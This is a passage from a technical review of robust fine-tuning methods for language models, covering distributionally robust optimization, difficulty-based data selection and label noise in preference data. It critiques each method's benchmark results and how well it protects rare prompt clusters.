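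The guarantee for a hidden cluster is also weak at the radii that work well in practice. Moving all the weight onto a group of share $p$ requires a radius of $1-p$, which is 0.995 for the cluster. At $\rho = 0.2$, the adversary can raise the cluster's share only from 0.5% to 20.5%, so the guarantee limits the cluster's mean loss to at most 4.9 times the robust loss.

Mandal and colleagues prove that, for linear reward models, the objective computed on batches of $n$ pairs differs from the exact one by at most the order of $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. That rate cannot hold for arbitrarily rare groups. For any batch size, there is a high-loss group so rare that almost every batch misses it, and the batch objective is then too low by nearly $\rho$ times the gap in loss. Even the invented cluster is missing from 73% of batches of 64 pairs. Their theorem for the policy step does account for rarity, by assuming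 that every prompt has probability at least $\nu$ and requiring a batch size that grows with $1/\nu^2$. With 100,000 equally likely prompts, that factor alone is ten billion.

The policy step has another limit. Ramesh and colleagues point out that if the reward model is fixed and the policy can adapt to each prompt separately, a worst case over groups does not change the best policy. The best distribution of responses to a prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, not on the prompt's weight. The same reasoning applies to a worst case over prompts. The weights can still matter when the model is too small to do well on every prompt or when training stops early, but they can't correct a reward model that gives harmful responses a high score. Mandal and colleagues' algorithm also sets the weights from one sampled response per prompt, so in practice its policy step ranks episodes.

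Their main experiments used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained reward models on 400,000 preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
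|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| Robust, ρ = 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

At $\rho = 0.2$, accuracy on reasoning rose by 4.6 points, about twice the combined standard error. The overall gain of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on Chat-Hard, the category where the standard model did worst, fell by 2.5 points, and accuracy on safety did not improve.

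Mandal and colleagues attribute the collapse at larger radii to the wide range of shifts the model must withstand. Wrong labels are another possible cause, because a larger radius puts more weight on the worst pair in each batch. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

They also highlight a 23.4-point gain on one part of the reasoning test, but it comes from a single run at $\rho = 0.4$. Average reasoning accuracy over five runs at that radius was well below the standard model's, so this run was probably not typical.

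The policies were tested under shift on two datasets. HHH-Alignment contains comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains chat questions. Each score is the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Method | Unified-Feedback (no shift) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.8 | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| Robust RLHF, ρ = 0.1 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
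| Standard DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

Robust RLHF gained little at other radii. Robust DPO did better, but its accuracy also rose by up to 3.6 points on test data from the same source as the training data. Protection against a shift can't explain that gain. Putting more weight on badly ranked pairs may have made training more effective.

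These experiments kept whole benchmarks out of training, but each score is an average over many kinds of prompts, so none of them isolates harm on a rare cluster. The researchers also compared the radii on the test benchmarks, so a developer who had to choose $\rho$ in advance might do worse.

### Group DRO over bins of difficulty

An adversary over groups needs a way to form them. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort prompts by how often the model solves them. They start from a common method for problems with checkable answers. The model samples several responses to a prompt, called rollouts, and each response gets an advantage

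$$A_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i+\varepsilon},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the reward of response $j$ to prompt $i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Their first method changes the weights of the prompts:

1. Sample eight responses to a prompt and count the prompt as solved if at least one is correct.
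2. Average this result over recent attempts and put the prompt in a bin by its solve rate, from 0–10% upwards. A prompt changes bins only when its rate has clearly crossed a boundary.
3. Keep a running average $S_b$ of the mean loss in each bin $b$.
4. Multiply the advantages of every prompt in the bin by $e^{\eta S_b}$, up to a cap.

Exponential weights correspond to a smooth version of the Group DRO objective,

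$$\min_\theta\; \frac1\eta\log\sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b(\theta)},$$

where $L_b$ is the mean loss in bin $b$. This is at most $(\log B)/\eta$ above the loss of the worst bin, or 0.23 with ten bins and $\eta = 10$.

Step 4 does not match this objective when the bins differ in size, because Group DRO does not account for size. If the multiplier applies to every prompt, a bin with 0.5% of the prompts and a multiplier of 5 gets only about 2.5% of the total weight when the other bins have a multiplier of 1. Panaganti and colleagues describe an optional correction for bin size.

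The second method leaves the weights alone and changes the number of rollouts, while keeping the average at four per prompt. If $v_b$ measures how noisy the training signal is in bin $b$, the allocation with the least overall noise is

$$n_b \propto \sqrt{v_b}.$$

If two bins are the same size and one is nine times as noisy as the other, the noisier bin gets six rollouts per prompt and the other gets two. The algorithm isn't given $v_b$, so it learns during training which numbers of rollouts work well. It also applies a penalty per rollout, which rises when training exceeds the budget.

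The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on 14,100 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight responses was correct.

| Model | Standard method | Weighted prompts | Allocated rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These are sizeable gains at the same average number of rollouts, although the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, the weighted method raised worst-group accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%. The main tests all use mathematics or science questions, and none measured harm or performance on a held-out cluster.

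A difficulty bin is a poor substitute for a harmful cluster, first because it mixes unrelated prompts. If every pair in the invented dataset had one checkable answer, a model that always failed on the cluster would also appear to fail on prompts with a wrong answer key. All 3,500 of these prompts would be in the bottom bin, and the cluster would make up only one seventh of it. Weighting the worst bin therefore has the same problem as CVaR.

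The measure of success is also unsuitable for preventing harm. A prompt counts as solved if at least one of eight responses is correct, which makes sense for a hard mathematics problem. But if half of a model's responses to a medical question are dangerous, at least one of eight will be safe 99.6% of the time, and the prompt will go into the easiest bin. A safety version would have to count a prompt as solved only when all eight responses are safe, and it would need a reliable way to recognize dangerous responses.

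Extra weight may also do nothing for the prompts the model handles worst. When all the sampled responses to a prompt fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and stays zero when multiplied by a larger weight. Sampling more rollouts can help. If the model succeeds on a prompt 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 8% with four rollouts and 28% with sixteen.

It is unclear whether the adversary finds the hardest prompts. The advantages for one prompt always sum to zero, so at the start of each update they cancel out in the prompt's mean loss. By the paper's definition, this leaves only the penalty for drift, which need not be higher for hard prompts. Panaganti and colleagues report that the weight moved mainly to bins 6 to 8, which by their definition contain prompts with a solve rate of 60% to 90%. Elsewhere they describe bin 0 as containing the solved problems,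 which would reverse the scale. If the definition is right, the method mostly upweighted prompts that the model could usually solve.

### Groups that the developer supplies

Ramesh and colleagues avoid these problems by applying Group DRO with known groups to the DPO loss. They also add the group's name or description to each prompt. In each step, the algorithm draws a preference pair at random from the whole dataset, which has $N$ pairs, $N_g$ of them in group $g$. It then updates the group's weight $a_g$,

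$$a_g \leftarrow a_g \exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big),$$

rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and takes a training step on the pair with the weight $a_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for a group's rarity. The algorithm would draw a pair from the hidden cluster only once in 200 steps, but each draw would count 200 times as much. A group's weight therefore grows at a rate set by its mean loss, regardless of the group's size. Because these draws are infrequent and count for so much, a rare group's weight changes in large, irregular jumps, so the step size $\eta$ should be small.

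In tests on survey data about global opinions, Ramesh and colleagues report much better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences between groups. The tests measured agreement with each group's opinions, not harm, and the algorithm had group labels throughout training. The method also requires the group label when someone uses the model, because it puts the group into the prompt. A developer can't supply the label for a hidden cluster at either stage.

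TPO, by Jian and Yang, also needs groups, but adds worst cases over the prompts within a group and over the preference labels. For the labels, it lets the adversary flip each one with a probability of up to $\rho_S$. If $M$ is the DPO margin, the amount by which training has moved the model towards the preferred response, the loss becomes

$$\log(1+e^{-M}) + \rho_S \max(M, 0).$$

Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by increasing the margin. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}$, which is about 2.9 at $\rho_S = 0.05$ and 1.4 at $\rho_S = 0.2$. This limits how confidently the model learns any single label. But the extra term is zero when $M$ is negative, as it is when the model ranks a mislabelled pair correctly. Such a pair trains the model towards the wrong preference at full strength until the model has started to learn the error.

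For the prompts, TPO changes the embedding $h$ of each prompt slightly in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the two responses the same. For the groups, it reweights them within a total variation distance $\rho_G$ of their training shares $p_g$. The full objective is roughly

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{a:\,\frac12\sum_g|a_g-p_g|\le\rho_G}\; \sum_g a_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\,\max_{\delta}\Big[\bar\ell(h_i+\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big],$$

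where $\bar\ell$ is the loss with the extra term, $\delta$ is a small change to the embedding and $\gamma$ is the price of a larger change. Small changes to an embedding may resemble a different wording of the same request. They do not turn a common topic into a rare one, so protection for a neglected topic has to come from the group weights.

In the main experiment, Jian and Yang trained small models to continue short social-media texts, with preferences based on how fearful or angry the continuation was. The dataset had no groups, so they made six by clustering embeddings of the prompts and responses, and gave them to the training algorithm. A learned partition can supply the groups, as in topic CVaR, but here the same clusters also defined the test groups. The smallest cluster had 3% of the training data, six times the share of the invented cluster. In a separate experiment on general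 instructions, they used the dataset's own categories.

The table gives worst-group accuracy when the test data contain all six clusters in equal numbers. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| Model | DPO | TPO, group weights only | Full TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.2 ± 0.9% | 76.8 ± 1.4% | 81.7 ± 0.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 83.4 ± 1.9% | 83.4 ± 2.1% | 83.5 ± 1.1% |

The group weights alone made almost no difference in the test designed for them. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing only the prompt embeddings gave 80.4%, so these changes probably account for most of TPO's gain. The full method helped more on two 3-billion-parameter models, raising worst-group accuracy from 74.5% to 78.5% and from 80.7% to 86.9%.

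Jian and Yang chose the settings by average validation accuracy, which is stricter than tuning on the worst group. They did not measure harm, though, and the method had access to every test group during training.

Jian and Yang tested wrong labels separately by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10% to 40% of the training pairs. rDPO, a method built for random swaps, did best when the swaps were random. TPO did best at high swap rates when an attacker swapped the pairs with the clearest preferences. They switched off the group weights and the changes to the prompts for this test, so it doesn't show whether the group weights would favour a cluster full of wrong labels.

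### CVaR with corrupted human feedback

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyses mathematically how wrong preferences affect CVaR. In its model, a learner acts in $K$ episodes, and after each one an annotator compares the result with a fixed reference. An attacker may flip up to $C$ of these comparisons in total. The learner estimates rewards from the comparisons and tries to maximize the CVaR of its reward.

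A flipped comparison distorts the estimated reward and so can change which episodes seem worst. CVaR can then give one of those episodes up to $1/\alpha$ times the weight it would have in an average, so at $\alpha = 0.005$ an error in its reward counts up to 200 times as much.

Ni and Lai bound the regret, the total amount by which the learner's CVaR falls short of the best possible over all the episodes. When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, the bound is of the order

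$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $\kappa$ is smaller when comparisons reveal less about differences in reward. In words, the cost of learning from clean comparisons grows with the square root of the number of episodes divided by $\alpha$. The cost of corruption grows in direct proportion to the number of flipped comparisons and to $1/\alpha$. Going from the ordinary average to $\alpha = 0.005$ multiplies the first cost by about 14 and the second by 200.

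More data reduces the first term per episode but not necessarily the second, the corruption term. If 3% of comparisons are wrong no matter how many are collected, that term stays at $0.03/\alpha$ times $d/\kappa$ per episode. At $\alpha = 0.005$ that is at least 6, more than the largest possible shortfall if rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, although actual performance may be much better.

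The analysis applies only indirectly to a language model with many prompts. It assumes that every episode starts from the same state, so there is no distribution of prompts from which to withhold a cluster. One could treat a random prompt as the first event in an episode, but CVaR would then be taken over prompts and responses together, and annotators would have to compare responses to different prompts.

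Ni and Lai's algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when few earlier ones had similar features, to limit the damage from flipped comparisons. In their simulations of four kinds of attack, this weighting lowered total regret compared with an unweighted version. However, comparisons from a rare cluster would also have few similar ones before them, so the weighting would reduce the influence of correct feedback about that cluster.

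## Fine-tuning on hard or easy examples: results that disagree

The methods in the earlier sections give extra weight to examples or prompts the model does badly on, on the assumption that a high loss usually marks data worth learning from. Several researchers have tested this assumption by changing the weight of difficult examples, without targeting any group, and measuring ordinary performance. Their results disagree. Dropping the hardest half of a preference dataset more than doubled one model's win rate, while duplicating the hardest 38% of a maths dataset made four models more accurate.

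The results conflict partly because the experiments measured different things, and one experiment traces another part of the conflict to the DPO loss. Wrong labels may explain some of the rest, but none of these experiments isolates their effect.

### When easier examples work better

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao and colleagues measured the difficulty of each preference pair with models that had not trained on it. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a model by DPO on each half, and computed its DPO loss on the other half. They repeated the split three times and averaged each pair's losses. This average closely tracks how late in training a model learns to rank a held-out pair correctly, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. Difficulty was also consistent across training runs, with models learning the pairs in a similar order.

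The Selective DPO filter keeps only the pairs with the lowest scores for training. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs with preferences based on a language model's ratings, it kept the easiest half. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 general instructions.

| Training | Mistral-7B, raw | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled |
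|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO with suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO on the easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The filter favours longer responses, but the gains are still 12.0 and 6.7 points after correcting for length. In a separate comparison, shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones. Gao and colleagues chose to keep half the pairs after seeing results on the same 805 instructions, scored by a different judge, so the method probably looks somewhat better than it is.

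Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later retested Selective DPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, with less favourable results. It raised Llama-3-8B's raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but slightly lowered the length-controlled rate. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the raw win rate was 1.1%, against 20.3% for ordinary DPO. A figure this low may reflect a failed run, but a developer shouldn't assume that Selective DPO works on every model.

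The filter would probably remove a hidden cluster. If the invented dataset consisted of preference pairs with the same losses, keeping the easiest half would drop the whole cluster, unless a model could learn the cluster from the 250 or so of its pairs in each half. Dropping it would barely affect the AlpacaEval score, because even if the cluster made up the same share of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, it would account for only four of them.

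Easy examples can also help a model keep what it already knows. Fine-tuning on one task often damages other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, give each example a fixed weight

$$w_i = e^{-\ell_i/\tau},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the pretrained model's loss on the example and $\tau$ is the median of these losses. Up to a constant factor, these weights minimize the weighted loss plus a penalty for uneven weights. A DRO adversary with the same kind of penalty would use $e^{+\ell_i/\tau}$, with the current model's loss, and Sanyal and colleagues describe their method as the opposite of DRO in spirit.

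They fine-tuned two models on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 maths problems with solutions. The GSM8K column measures the new skill, and the other three columns measure abilities the models had before fine-tuning.

| Model | Training | GSM8K (maths) | Common sense | MMLU (knowledge) | MBPP (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 24.5% | 57.2% | 49.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | standard | 63.4% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 16.8% |
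| Gemma 2 2B | easy examples upweighted | 62.6% | 57.6% | 49.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 26.0% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | standard | 67.0% | 50.7% | 45.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | easy examples upweighted | 65.6% | 54.3% | 51.9% | 36.0% |

With Gemma, the method lowered the GSM8K score by 0.8 points but kept an average of 5.4 points more on the other three tests, with most of that advantage coming from coding. A simple penalty on moving the parameters away from their starting values gave about four fifths of the advantage and lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.5 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing the model less, rather than from which examples it learns.

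In the invented dataset, the median loss is 0.2. A pair in the hidden cluster would get about one eight-thousandth of an ordinary pair's weight, and a wrongly labelled pair even less, so the method would effectively delete both.

### When harder examples work better

Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, start from the idea that models learn simple features first. An example's loss falls as soon as the model finds one easy feature that helps predict it, so a loss that stays high suggests that the example contains only harder ones. They gave such examples more weight in MathInstruct, a set of 262,000 maths problems from 13 sources:

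1. Train Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on a third of an epoch and save five checkpoints.
2. Record the loss on every example at each checkpoint.
3. Cluster these loss trajectories into two groups.
4. Duplicate the examples in the group with the higher average loss, about 38% of the data, and fine-tune the target model on the enlarged dataset.

For two models they also duplicated the same number of random or easy examples. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

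| Model | No duplicates | Random | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.2% | 28.3% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.3% | not tested | not tested | 20.5% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.5% | not tested | not tested | 58.0% |

Adding random duplicates made almost no difference, so the gains did not come from the extra training steps. The gains are modest, between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of up to 18% is the relative gain for Gemma, which rose from 17.3% to 20.5%.

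Hard examples can also help with preference data. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank pairs by the DPO margin of an existing aligned model and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. A small margin means a high DPO loss, so their measure of difficulty is essentially the one Gao and colleagues use, computed with a different model. But they keep the pairs that Selective DPO would discard first.

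On four datasets, DPO on the hardest tenth of pairs gave length-controlled win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than DPO on a random tenth. On UltraFeedback, its win rate matched that of the full dataset, at 18.4%. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models and tested them on RewardBench. On Chat-Hard, the category with deliberately difficult comparisons, models trained on the hardest tenth scored 1.6 to 13.6 points higher than those trained on a random tenth. On reasoning, the difference ranged from 5.7 points lower to 0.2 points higher. This is some evidence that training on hard pairs helps specifically with hard prompts, although Chat-Hard is a large, known category.

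### Which explanations have researchers tested?

The two maths experiments seem to conflict because they measured different outcomes. Duplicating easy examples lowered the maths scores of Gangavarapu and colleagues' models by about 1.5 points, and upweighting them lowered the GSM8K scores of Sanyal and colleagues' models by 0.8 and 1.4 points. The experiments therefore agree about the new skill. Sanyal and colleagues still favour easy examples because they also count abilities outside maths, which the other experiment did not test. If the pretrained model already handled the prompts in a hidden cluster well, limiting how much the model changes may protect them, but otherwise they need more weight.

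To test the effect of model capacity directly, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on a small preference dataset, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. The 3B model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs and the 14B model with the easiest 81%. The comparison isolates the effect of size within one model family, but it can't explain why Gangavarapu and colleagues' smaller models gained from hard examples, or why the weakest of them gained most.

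Pang and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss function. They defined a difficult pair as one whose two responses had nearly equal ratings, and found 7,387 such pairs in UltraFeedback. They first trained a model by DPO on the other pairs, from easy to difficult. They then compared stopping there with continuing DPO on the difficult pairs and with switching to SFT on the preferred responses from those pairs. SFT gave the highest length-controlled win rate. Whether training on difficult pairs helps or hurts can therefore depend on the loss.

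A likely reason is that DPO rewards only the difference between two responses. When they are very similar, training can lower the probability of both. SFT always raises the probability of the preferred response, and Gangavarapu and colleagues also trained on demonstrations, so this difference between DPO and SFT could explain part of the conflict. But switching to SFT for about half the data, instead of the hardest tenth, reduced the length-controlled win rate to 3.8%, below ordinary DPO's 9.4%. Even with the best threshold, the method did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of general prompts, scoring 16.6% against 20.4%.

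Researchers have only partly tested how the definition of difficulty affects the results. Pang and colleagues got similar results whether they used reward-model scores or a language model's ratings. Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both used UltraFeedback and measured difficulty in nearly the same way, yet they recommend opposite ends of the difficulty ranking. Their studies differ in the models used to compute difficulty, the models trained and the amount of data. The most informative comparison would vary these one at a time, which nobody has done.

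The remaining explanation is label reliability. Maths solutions are probably more reliable than judgements about which response is better, but neither side measured its error rate. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, high-quality dataset. Performance did not recover, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. But this test can only detect very high error rates. Flipping every label in a set makes the labels more accurate only if more than half of them are wrong, which here would mean more than 20% of the dataset. If a quarter of the hardest pairs had wrong labels, flipping them all would leave three quarters wrong.

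Flipping only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores is a better test of whether label noise contributed to the harm, and it raised win rates by less than a point. But flipping can't repair a pair whose responses are both bad or equally good. Gao and colleagues also saw a larger drop from difficult pairs on UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than on the cleaner dataset, so noise may have contributed to the harm.

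### Wrong and disputed labels in preference and safety data

Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend on what counts as an error. Several are for HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports faults in 14.9% of 1,490 randomly chosen records. The faults ranged from preferring unhelpful evasions to preferring harmful instructions over a safe refusal.

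In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's predictions differed from 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Some of these predictions could be wrong. But DPO on the flipped labels improved on the SFT model more than DPO on the original labels did, so many of the flips were probably corrections.

Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores each annotator gave for similar prompts, and counts a pair as conflicting if the scores differ by at least 15 points. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified, because the prompts were not identical.

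Safety data raises a different problem, because a label can be right for one training method and wrong for another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the responses in two datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred response unsafe | Rejected response safe | Pairs left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 43,452 | 82.2% | 2.1% | 16.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 49,388 | 6.6% | 87.2% | 8.0% |

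The filter kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. The 82.2% is not an error rate, because PKU-SafeRLHF annotators marked the *safer* of two responses, which could still be harmful, and in HH-RLHF a rejected response was often just less helpful.

When both responses in a pair are unsafe, the pair can still be correctly labelled for DPO, but the preferred response is a bad demonstration for SFT. This is a risk for Pang and colleagues' method because two similarly harmful responses may get nearly equal ratings, and the method would then train the model to imitate one of them.

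### Adding noise to fine-tuning data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuning on wrong labels with fine-tuning on inputs that contain typos. The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To create wrong labels, they reversed a review's sentiment label, or replaced an answer or translation with one from another example. To create typos, they altered about 10% of the words in the input. The table shows accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering and, for translation, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

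| Task | Model | Clean | 20% wrong labels | 30% | 40% | 40% with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Question answering | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Question answering | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
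| Translation | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong labels did the most damage, while typos and grammatical errors had little effect. Some results are erratic. For example, Llama-2's question-answering score is much lower at 30% noise than at 40%, so the exact figures aren't very reliable.

The models were trained with equal weights on all examples. Only 3% of the labels in the invented dataset are wrong, well below the tested range, but in the earlier JTT example, upweighting gave those labels 36% of the training weight. Putting more weight on a few wrong labels isn't the same as having many of them, but the comparison suggests that upweighting could make a tolerable error rate harmful.

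Labelling errors made by a language model can be harder to detect than labels replaced at random. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) used large language models to label names of people, places and other entities, then trained smaller models on those labels. On the OntoNotes dataset, the labelling model had an F1 score of 66.2. A smaller model scored 65.5 when trained on its labels and 82.0 when trained on clean labels. The smaller model had apparently learned many of the errors, and once a model has learned an error, its loss on that error is no longer high.

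### Separating hard examples from mislabelled ones

Some methods track how training proceeds, on the theory that models learn correct examples sooner than mislabelled ones. *MANTRA* (2025) fits a mixture of bell curves to the losses during training and removes the examples in the high-loss part. In the invented dataset, a split into low and high losses would group the cluster (loss 2.0) with the wrong labels (loss 3.0). *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns that a score based on early prediction errors has the same problem, because correct but ambiguous examples can score as high as mislabelled ones, and a simple threshold may discard both.

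Following an example for longer during training may help distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), the model's predictions for hard but correctly labelled images sometimes matched the label and sometimes didn't, while its predictions for mislabelled images mostly kept disagreeing with the label. But predictions for a correctly labelled cluster that the model never learns would also keep disagreeing with the labels. The full history may add little when choosing useful hard examples. Gangavarapu and colleagues report that loss trajectories worked better than the final loss, but their averages support this only for Phi-2. The final loss did slightly better for the other two models they tested.

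Other methods use held-out data to set the weights. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, compute each example's weight from two numbers, the probability $s$ that the model gives to the recorded label and its highest probability for any label, $m$:

$$W = \sigma(\alpha s - m) + \sigma(m - \beta s) + e^{-(\delta s - m)^2/2}.$$

The three terms respond mainly to easy, hard and moderate examples. After each training batch, the method adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ on a validation batch, which may itself contain wrong labels. Moturu and colleagues report better accuracy on general and medical images, and improved fairness on the Adult census data. But if the model gives 5% probability to the recorded label and 95% to another, the example gets the same weight whether the annotator or the model is wrong, whatever the values of the three parameters.

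A trusted set with corrected labels gives more information. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) mostly uses the detectors' default settings, but briefly tests tuning them on a small validation set with both noisy and corrected labels. But a small random set would contain few examples from a rare cluster, so it could not show whether a detector was discarding that cluster's examples.

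Relabelling keeps every example but changes some of the targets. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that selects the five most important safety rules for each HH-RLHF pair and uses them to relabel it. In most of the safety tests, reward models trained on the new labels did better than those trained on the human labels. Explicit rules could protect a rare cluster if they covered its subject.

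Relabelling by a model's own preference is riskier. Suppose again that the invented dataset consists of preference pairs, and that a model's preferences contradict all 3,500 high-loss labels. Flipping them would correct the 3,000 wrong labels but reverse the 500 correct ones in the cluster. The error rate would fall from 3% to 0.5%, so average performance would probably improve, but every label in the cluster would now be wrong. The better average results in *RLTHF* therefore can't show that its flips were safe for rare prompts.

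Comparing similar examples can reveal errors that have an ordinary loss. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, one kind of flawed HH-RLHF record looked normal until the model had seen similar records that consistently followed the opposite preference. Filters that scored each record alone missed more than 99% of these flawed records. But as in the label repair by Stromberg and colleagues, neighbours from a common topic could outvote a rare cluster.

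The closest evidence on rare correct labels comes from Merdjanovska and colleagues, who studied the labelling of names in text. Name labels are rare because most words are not part of a name. When the model disagreed with a word's label, they used a threshold estimated from the model's confidence to decide whether to ignore that word. They applied this rule either to all disagreements or only to one type. The table gives average F1 scores for the small model DistilBERT.

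| Dataset | Ordinary training | All disagreements | Only words labelled "not a name" | Only words labelled as names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |

Applying a single rule to all disagreements did worse than ordinary training, slightly on NoiseBench and clearly on the other two datasets. Ignoring disputed name labels also lowered the score on those two, probably because it threw away correct examples of the rarer class, but it helped on NoiseBench, where wrong name labels were more common. The best rule usually targeted the most common type of error, which a developer could identify by reading a sample of the data. These scores cover whole datasets, so they don't show whether the successful rules also preserved the rarest kinds of name.

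## Finding rare failures by search and by observing use

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, so it can't protect kinds of prompts that are missing from the training data. It also misses harm that doesn't raise the training loss. Developers can look for these failures by sampling many responses to risky prompts or by studying what users ask. Such searches have exposed failures that ordinary tests missed, and in one set of experiments on small models, training on the failures they found reduced bad responses to new prompts. But most searches start from prompts that someone already thought to test. They also usually rely on an automatic judge, whose mistakes matter more the rarer the failure is.

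### Harm that reweighting cannot reach

Suppose a failing kind of prompt occurs once in a million. A random sample of 100,000 prompts contains none of them with probability

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

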